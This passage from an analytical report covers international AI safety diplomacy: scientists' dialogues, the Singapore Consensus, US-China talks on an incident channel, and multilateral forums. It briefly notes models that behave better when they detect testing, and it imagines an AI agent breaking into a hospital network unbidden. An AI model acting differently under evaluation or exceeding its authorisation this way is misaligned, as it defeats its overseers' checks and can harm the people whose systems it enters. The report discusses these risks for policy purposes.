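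A government could start most of the London proposals on its own. The signatories wanted governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and to learn to test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. Developers would let trusted defenders use a new model early, to fix security holes before anyone else had access. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers' requests. The boldest proposal was a legal agreement, rather than voluntary promises, to test models before release and delay any that pass a danger threshold. The signatories thought delay mattered most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because nobody can recall them after release.

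The London text omits much of what the earlier meetings asked for. It does not call for red lines or an international body to enforce them, and it mainly treats loss of control as a possible later danger. The signatories said cyberattacks had become the most urgent danger, and that some frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. If that is right, the Beijing limit on cyberattacks may already have failed, because it covered what a system can do as well as what it does. In Kimmel's poll, veterans of US-China talks also rated misuse by criminals and terrorists among the most promising subjects. The signatories may therefore have changed their focus partly for tactical reasons, though they did not say so.

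Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London text in Chinese and English, and the two versions do not quite match. The English version puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the official Chinese translation puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A more important difference is in the definition of "non-state actors". The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese one covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking group that works for a government could therefore fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. This matters little in an appeal by scientists, but it would be a loophole in an agreement between governments.

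IDAIS is closer to a visible coalition than the security dialogues are, because it makes public demands and has lasted three years. But its members are individuals, so a signature from someone at ByteDance or Anthropic does not bind the company. Its demands also change from one meeting to the next, which makes sense for scientists responding to new evidence but makes it harder for a legislator to say what the group wants.

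### The Singapore Consensus

A larger group meets in Singapore to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), from the Singapore Conference on AI, aims to identify areas of technical safety research that people broadly agree are valuable. More than 100 experts from eleven countries met in April 2025 to draw up the first edition, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025). A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from thirteen countries, led to a new edition in July.

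*Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes how the organisers chose the priorities. They started with a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other recent attempts to rank research topics. They sent it to a steering committee and everyone attending, then revised it over several rounds of written comments and discussion. The paper mentions no vote. "Consensus" here seems to mean that the text survived criticism from the attendees, who already cared about AI safety.

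Five of the fourteen committee members work at Chinese organisations. All four founders of IDAIS are on the committee, so the agreement between IDAIS and the Singapore group is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it appears. The list of contributors is broader. It includes people from the Western companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. ByteDance had stayed away from the Geneva meetings of 2023. The list also includes people from the government-backed AI institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, but nobody from a US government body. All the contributors took part as individuals, so their participation does not mean that their employers have agreed to anything.

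The first edition sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. The second added a fourth, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This area covers monitoring, reporting incidents and fixing weaknesses quickly. According to Casper and Mindermann, new models had increased the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They also estimated that open-weight models were three to twelve months behind the frontier.

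Loss of control remains a priority in Singapore, although it had become less of one in London. Some models can now tell when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. The contributors want tests that still work on such models, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure a person can interrupt it.

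The most useful argument for this subject is that rivals can share research in what the authors call "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that gives a competitor little advantage and reduces a danger to everyone. An AI accident in one country can harm people in another and frighten the public away from AI everywhere, so even a company that cares only about its own profits has a reason to help its rivals avoid accidents. Boeing and Airbus share safety information for this reason, although they compete for orders.

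The candidates for cooperation include standards for managing risk, thresholds for when a model is too dangerous, and some kinds of evaluation and verification. One possible verification method is hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. The authors exclude sensitive intellectual property.

Casper and Mindermann write that sharing much of this research carries little or no competitive disadvantage, but they also say that companies hesitate to use AI agents because the agents are unreliable and insecure. If so, the first company to solve that problem could win many customers and might not want to share the solution. The argument works better for danger thresholds, which nobody can sell, than for methods that make a product work. The comparison with aircraft makers is also limited, because Boeing does not have to worry that Airbus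 will use a safety bulletin to attack it, while American and Chinese laboratories might have that worry about each other.

The Singapore Consensus does not call for particular laws, and its authors describe it as a scientific document, not a policy one. That probably helps explain why employees of so many competing companies could sign it. It also means that the document cannot serve as a coalition's shared public demand.

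### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has a more official origin, since the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for it. Bengio chairs it, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what the risks are, and how well the available protections work.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had an expert advisory panel, with members nominated by twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and they had full control over its content. Governments have more say over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. Leaving governments out of the editing prevents diplomats from altering the science, but it also makes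 it easier for governments to ignore the findings, since they never agreed to them.

China probably took part in the 2026 panel and the United States probably did not, but the evidence is thin. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), an opinion newsletter, listed China among the report's backers and said that the US had refused to back it. Backing the report does not necessarily mean nominating a panel member.

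Either way, Americans contributed, including Russell, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent sceptic of predictions about superintelligent AI. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are also listed as contributors. Readers in Washington can therefore see that American scientists were involved, but a US official may feel no obligation to respond to the findings.

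### Who keeps the work going

A few organisations arrange these meetings, write the drafts and explain each country's debate to the other.

**Safe AI Forum**, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs IDAIS. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an American AI safety research organisation, and takes no money from companies that develop AI. For each meeting it finds a local partner, such as the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in London, or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. In China, this gives the American group a host that officials already know and trust. Between meetings, the forum visits Chinese researchers. In March 2026, the month of its workshop at Fudan, Heide led a delegation to Yao's AI college at Tsinghua.

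Some of the forum's staff sign the IDAIS statements. The forum can speak for itself and accurately report what the signatories agreed, but it has no mandate from either government and no membership it could mobilise to support a demand.

**Concordia AI** does similar work from Beijing. Its founder, Brian Tse, sits on the Singapore committee, and his colleague Oskar Galeev was a lead writer of the 2026 edition. Tse also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal, according to its *Individual Signatories* list. Concordia AI holds forums on frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At one of these, a speaker proposed devoting 10% of AI research effort to safety, far less than the third that IDAIS had asked for. Dawn Song of Berkeley warned there that attackers could easily defeat existing safety methods, according to Concordia AI's newsletter.

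That newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is one of the main ways for English-speaking readers to follow the Chinese debate. In 2025 it reported that Zheng Nanning had warned at the Shanghai conference that AI systems might improve themselves until people lost control of them (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). Zheng is a scientist who had briefed China's top leaders on AI that April. The newsletter also reported that Hinton had discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials. Foreigners who know only the official speeches would miss Zheng's warning, and perhaps Hinton's discussions too.

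Concordia AI is most reliable as a guide to what Chinese experts and officials are saying. It is not a government body and cannot say what Beijing will accept. The Chinese authorities can close an organisation that displeases them, so it has to be careful about how it criticises Chinese policy, which makes its silence on a subject harder to interpret.

**The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace**, a think tank in Washington, studies Chinese AI policy for an American audience. Scott Singer, co-director of its China AI Initiative, and his colleague Jane Munga worked on Carnegie's contribution to the International AI Safety Report. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Singer and Munga (2026) call the report the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, signed the statement at the Venice meeting.

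Carnegie's researchers also contribute to the policy debate. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites Singer and the researcher Christina Knight, who argued that technical experts from the two countries could and should work together on controlling AI risks. It also cites Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at Carnegie, who thought China had begun to take the risks more seriously. His evidence was a realistic account of the weaknesses of Chinese models, published by an important Chinese technical committee. This is better evidence than a speech because the committee was admitting to faults in its own country's models. Carnegie can explain such documents to Americans, but it represents neither government.

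**The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA)** is the closest of these organisations to the Chinese state. Its Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and "network" is more accurate because its members are existing institutions, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Foreigners often treat it as China's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. A common doubt is that it mostly represents China abroad and does little testing of its own.

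CnAISDA's activities at the World AI Conference in July 2025 support the doubt. It hosted a session on AI development and safety, where a deputy mayor of Shanghai and an official from a centre under China's main planning agency gave speeches. Hinton, Bengio and Yao attended. The head of CAICT, with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state research institute, presented safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. These expanded on promises published by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024 and added sections on frontier risks and international cooperation. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, carried the announcement.

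The same announcement also gave a reason to expect more testing, because CAICT said it would work with the companies that had signed and use disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice. But the promise came from CAICT, which already had its own staff and relationship with those companies, while CnAISDA provided a platform for announcing it.

There is little public sign that this has changed since. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists experts from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes under those institutes' names. It lists the Chinese experts under CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and other organisations, but none under CnAISDA. China may have many people who can test advanced models, but they seem to do it for CnAISDA's members rather than for CnAISDA itself. A foreign government that wanted to compare test results with China would probably learn more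 from those members, and could use CnAISDA to find out whom to contact.

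## Government talks between the United States and China

The two governments have talked about AI much less often than the scholars and scientists have. Between November 2023 and November 2026, they publicly confirmed one meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in 2024, and one discussion of it during trade talks, in New York in 2026. Their presidents also discussed AI at five summits. Most of what outsiders know comes from readouts, the short accounts that each government publishes after a meeting, and the two governments' accounts often differ.

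### Geneva, Lima and the freeze

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council.

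The White House described the meeting as talks on "AI risk and safety". Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported the Chinese readout, which called the meeting an intergovernmental dialogue and described a wider agenda that included AI's place in economic development. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and it objected to US "restrictions and suppression" on AI. The two sides announced no agreement and no date for another round.

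The Asia Society blames the choice of delegates for much of this. Generalist diplomats and White House staff led the talks, and it says technical expertise was "sorely lacking". Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* lists the agencies that took part. China sent six, including its internet regulator and its science ministry. As far as he knows, the Americans came only from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. So China at least sent the relevant agencies, though it may not have sent anyone who tests models. Outside analysts made these judgments two years later, and the participants may remember the talks differently.

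In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written readout. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The statement covers only the decision to launch. It does not mention software that might interpret radar signals or advise a president on how to respond, so a person could order a launch because of a machine's false alarm without either country violating the statement. It also includes no way to verify compliance. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva round with producing the statement. But the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the same principle before Geneva, so it is hard to say who deserves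 the credit.

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the State Department envoy's position disappeared and the Geneva channel lapsed. The Asia Society thinks this happened mainly because no institution with technical knowledge and authority backed the channel. That may be part of the reason, but new presidents often drop their predecessors' projects, however well staffed. Biden's officials also held no second round in the eight months they had to arrange one. By January 2026 a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was publicly calling for the official dialogue to resume.

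### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US government issued no matching statement, which the Asia Society took as a sign that it was less ready for the talks than China. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements.

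Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China announced the talks without naming a subject. Before the summit, its ambassador in Washington had spoken more generally about taking precautions, which the ambassador compared to checking the brakes before setting off. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models, but she warned that China would not accept rules for assessing risk written by the United States alone.

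Bessent also said the talks might start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides had still not set a date. On 4 September, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the coming meeting as the first official talks of Trump's second term that would be only about AI.

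The Chinese accounts describe a meeting mostly about trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has AI in its headline but gives it only one sentence, at the end, and names nobody from an agency that deals with AI. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesman described the talks as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither article describes the separate session with specialists that Chen's sources had expected, though one may have taken place.

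Discussing AI in the trade talks has the advantage that Bessent and He already meet regularly and can both reach their presidents. But it also makes it easier to trade AI safety for something else, such as chips or tariffs, and a trade dispute could interrupt the discussions about AI.

### The September summit

Before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. Xi's remarks at the White House on 24 September seemed to differ. He said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

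The summit ended the next day. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that it had finished without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet, which was not a joint text signed by both countries. According to the fact sheet, they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The White House also promised that "the next exchange will occur by November 2026", as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

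The White House said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". The following Monday, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue exchanges through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", nearly the same name Beijing used in 2024. He again asked for the UN to have a central role. The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless, but specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which don't exist yet. The two sides would have to settle which systems they mean before writing an agreement.

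It is also unclear when the dialogue began. "Next exchange" implies that the New York talks were the first. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, also citing the US administration, reported that the first talks would take place in November. According to the same article, Bessent thought the dialogue might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, among other subjects, so he had widened the agenda since May.

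### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the organisation behind the unofficial digital economy dialogue, that the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times reported that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

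Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) noted. Bessent's department, which is in charge of talking to China about AI, had directed and written the rule with the National Security Council, according to a Bloomberg report that Mint carried.

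Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The readout includes no remarks by Trump about AI.

The American accounts went further. At a White House briefing the next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when anyone would negotiate them.

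It isn't clear whether the exchange due by November took place. Xinhua's and KJZZ's accounts of the summit do not mention a delegation, a separate session on AI or any results from one. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" would be the presidents' own meeting. If so, the presidents had an hour to cover AI, trade, Taiwan, drugs and online fraud. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

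The May summit also produced a Board of Trade. China's commerce ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its agriculture working group would meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI dialogue had no comparable public record. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

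### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not have autonomy over "major military actions".

These are different limits. Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. A rule about "any military decisions" could restrict those guns, while a rule about "major military actions" probably would not, though nobody has said what counts as major. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in Lima. An officer who spends two seconds approving a computer's choice of target is involved in the decision but may not control it in any useful sense.

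VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Bessent may have been reporting something the leaders said in private, or he may have read Xi's general remark about human control as applying to military decisions. The Chinese readout doesn't settle which, because it doesn't mention military decisions. The nuclear statement gave officials an agreed sentence to cite, but here they have only Bessent's recollection, so neither military has a text to apply.

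Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He agreed with the reported understanding and thought that without clear limits, commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have been working on such scenarios, but the presidents' reported agreement is too vague to show which ones it would cover.

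### How an incident channel would work

Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, as Berkowitz noted. But a telephone is only part of what the governments would need. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network one Saturday night, although nobody told it to. Several things would have to happen before Beijing received a useful warning:

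1. The company would have to notice the break-in and tell the US government. Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, thinks this would take reporting rules in each country, and the governments have not announced a common system.
2. Officials in Washington would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. The two governments have not published a threshold.
3. Someone would have to contact the right person in Beijing, and that person would have to answer. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Neither government has said who would do the job.
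4. The message would have to explain what had happened, whether the agent was still active and what the Chinese hospital should do. Berkowitz reported that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.
5. The Americans would have to warn China without giving away secrets, such as an unknown security flaw that the agent had used. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments have published no rules for this either.

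So far, then, the two sides have publicly agreed only that there should be a channel.

The threshold may be the hardest of these to agree on. Triolo suggested the governments might notify each other whenever an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold gives an earlier warning, but it could produce many messages about minor incidents, each giving a rival information about a company's weaknesses. Raising the threshold avoids that problem, but the warning might then come only after serious harm, such as a hospital shutting down.

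Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel of this kind suits accidents fairly well, because the country responsible has a reason to explain them quickly. A deliberate attack by a criminal group is harder to handle, because the country where the group is based may not know about it, and if it does, the other side may suspect that the government was involved. Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly important infrastructure, should reach the two leaders quickly. Technical staff would therefore need a way to pass messages up at any hour.

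Even a prompt message might not convince anyone, as the experts who later met in Thailand found in their exercise about an accidental attack. The channel would be more useful if the two sides had already explained to each other how they test AI systems, one of the subjects Bessent hoped to discuss. Trying the channel on small incidents before a large one would also help.

### Who could speak for each side

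The split between technical knowledge and political authority in both capitals makes it hard to pair up negotiators. Sheehan's survey matches Chinese agencies to possible subjects for the dialogue, and the Asia Society describes the agencies on both sides. Taken together, they suggest the following counterparts:

| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AI policy | National Development and Reform Commission | No clear owner; Treasury leads the talks |
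| Testing of advanced models | Cyberspace Administration of China and its standards bodies | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Long-term direction of the science | Ministry of Science and Technology | Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| Cyberattacks | Ministries of public security and state security | National Security Agency and other cyber agencies |
| Nuclear misuse of models | No clear equivalent | Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency |
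| Strategic stability | Foreign ministry's arms control department | State Department's arms control bureau |

As Sheehan expected, Bessent's counterpart at the New York talks was He Lifeng, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. He used to run the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which coordinates AI policy across the ministries. Party leaders gave the commission that coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced it, and Sheehan isn't sure how well the coordination works. Bessent has Trump's confidence but only a small staff, and the Treasury has not traditionally done much work on AI.

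If the talks turn to testing, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, would be a more useful partner. It already makes developers register their models and test them before release. Most of this testing has been about political content, though over the past two years the agency and its standards bodies have paid more attention to cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control. Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs the party commission above it. But the agency has little experience of discussing technical matters with foreign officials. Sheehan finds that, throughout the Chinese system, the people with power are often not the ones with experience of talking to Americans.

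The American counterpart would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies let it evaluate their models, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June administration officials told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations, according to press reports cited by the Asia Society.

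An executive order that month created a voluntary process in which US agencies can test a model's cyber abilities for up to 30 days before its release. The benchmark used to decide which models qualify is classified. American officials would struggle to agree with China on a warning threshold based on that benchmark without revealing part of it. They may find it easier to base a threshold on the harm an incident causes.

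CnAISDA is a network of Chinese AI safety institutions whose members do the testing, so it may be a less natural partner for the American centre than it seems. Sheehan reports that Chinese experts pressed for such a body in 2024, after foreign contacts told them that China would need an AI safety institute to have any chance of joining a new international network. People told him that the resulting association came under the National Development and Reform Commission. The Asia Society hopes the official dialogue will push China to put a smaller group of the members in charge.

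Nuclear misuse might be an easier subject to start with. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. China's own AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among its risks. The Asia Society thinks these may be more workable subjects than cyberattacks, because American officials are especially sensitive about Chinese hacking. However, Chinese institutions don't appear to have the same arrangements for classified testing with security agencies.

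Analysts also disagree about the role of arms control officials. Sheehan thinks China's foreign ministry should send its arms control department, which now coordinates the ministry's AI work, rather than the regional department it sent to Geneva. The Asia Society agrees that the equivalent American bureau is the natural place to discuss the risk of escalation. But it doubts that an arms control approach would work for the testing and release of commercial models, because companies have so much money at stake. The two governments could use separate working groups for these subjects, though they would then need to find even more qualified people.

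The officials who make military decisions are harder to reach. China's foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate with Americans but cannot direct the Chinese military, which has its own channels for following AI. The Shenzhen understanding can change how either military uses AI only if the defence establishments turn it into orders, which neither Bessent nor He can do.

Sheehan expects the important steps to be domestic for now, with the two countries explaining new risks to each other and sharing some testing methods. He does not expect the dialogue to produce a bargain in which one country acts because the other has promised to. Such exchanges would require less of the negotiators than a bargain, since a Chinese regulator and an American testing centre could compare how they check a model for dangerous abilities without either speaking for its whole government. An incident channel would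 need more formal arrangements, because the person answering it outside working hours would have to know which officials to alert.

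## Efforts that include other powers

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a United Nations panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Those shares explain why so much diplomacy concentrates on these two countries. But nothing announced about the US-China incident channel provides for warning a third country, such as Indonesia, if an American company's AI agent breaks into a network there.

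Most of the wider forums produce non-binding declarations. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a binding treaty, but it mainly concerns human rights and democracy. The US, the UK and the EU signed it in 2024, but China, Russia and India have not.

### The United Nations

The widest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, academics and campaign groups. The US sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's top technology official, asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

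The modest American delegation was unsurprising, because in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had told the Security Council that the US would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. At the same meeting, a Chinese vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked the major powers to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. The next day, Ma endorsed the new dialogue and the scientific panel that advises it, according to AI Safety in China.

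That panel has 40 members, and its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It is separate from Bengio's International AI Safety Report. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 over American opposition. In its first report, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

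The governments in Geneva did not all want the same thing from the dialogue. Before the meeting, more than 1,500 organisations and governments submitted written views. Governments' top priority was "capacity-building", which means helping countries get the skills, data and computing power to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A government whose hospitals can't afford AI has good reason to care about access, but governments' focus on capacity-building makes the UN an awkward place to decide how to test the most advanced models.

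About two weeks after the Geneva meeting, Brookings and a European think tank held a discussion of it under the Chatham House Rule. According to Tanner and colleagues, some participants saw the dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it too abstract. The participants also doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the US and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents that involve open-weight models. The General Assembly has approved only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

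### The summits, the institutes and the G7

Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits in November 2023, at Bletchley Park. The US, China, India, the EU and other governments signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain did not invite Russia. Later summits took place in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the next will be in Switzerland.

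The summit series has moved away from its original subject, and the Paris and Delhi summits were largely about investment and the benefits of AI. China and India signed the Paris declaration, but the US and the UK refused. In Delhi, the US and China both endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives. It is useful that the two countries still attend, but they can most easily agree on a text that commits them to very little.

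More technical work happens in the network of AI safety institutes, which the US launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The members, which include the EU, the UK, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, have tested models together to compare their methods. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names. It may simply describe the work more accurately, because governments that disagree about regulation can still compare how they measure a model's abilities.

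China, Russia and India are not members. In July 2026 the Chinese state research institute CAICT launched its own initiative in Geneva, inviting organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. Two groups of countries could end up with tests whose results nobody can compare. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the US and China might also split over standards for AI agents.

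The G7, a club of rich democracies, excludes China and Russia by design, though France invited India to the June 2026 summit in Évian as a guest. The leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, and discussions at the summit covered sharing information about AI incidents. But the leaders' clearest commitments on AI were about protecting children. A month before the summit, the group had updated the Hiroshima process, its system for AI companies to report how they manage risks, but the leaders did not mention it in their declarations.

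### Conferences on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on military AI, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). In The Hague in 2023, the US and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul the following year, the US endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, including Britain and France but not the US or China.

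None of these texts is binding, so the refusals had no immediate legal effect, but they show that support from the two leading AI powers has weakened since 2023. Russia is an even larger gap, because the hosts did not invite it to the first two conferences, and it has been using AI-assisted drones in its war in Ukraine.

### China's conference and its new organisation

Every July, China hosts the World AI Conference, a trade fair and diplomatic event in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Asia Society lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia among the reported founders. No major Western democracy joined, and India does not appear among the reported members.

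WAICO mostly offers help with using AI. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that few African countries had joined.

There are two common views of WAICO's purpose. One is that China wants to set standards, and make other countries dependent on its technology, before the UN agrees on anything binding. The other is that WAICO complements the UN, as Ma said of the idea in 2025, which fits its focus on training and computing power. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. He recommends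 that Western governments take part as observers and contribute to its technical work. That seems sensible, since observers could see whether the organisation was writing standards without endorsing them.

Several people in Shanghai also told Graylin, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety testing, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work and perhaps linked to the UN. But they doubted that the US would keep to an agreement.

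The US has a rival project, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU. Some participants in the Brookings discussion worried that WAICO and Pax Silica together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. So far countries have not had to choose between them, and Kazakhstan has joined both.

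| Forum | US | China | Russia | India | EU | UK | Binding rules on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Working level | Member | Member | Member | Senior official | Member | No |
| AI summits | Yes | Yes | Not at Bletchley | Host, 2026 | Yes | Host, 2023 | No |
| Institute network | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| G7 | Leader | No | No | Guest, 2026 | Leaders | Leader | No |
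| REAIM | Yes; rejected 2026 text | Yes; rejected 2026 text | Not in 2023 or 2024 | Yes | Through member states | Yes | No |
| WAICO | No | Founder | Founder | Not among reported members | No | No | No clear commitments |

### Links between pairs of countries

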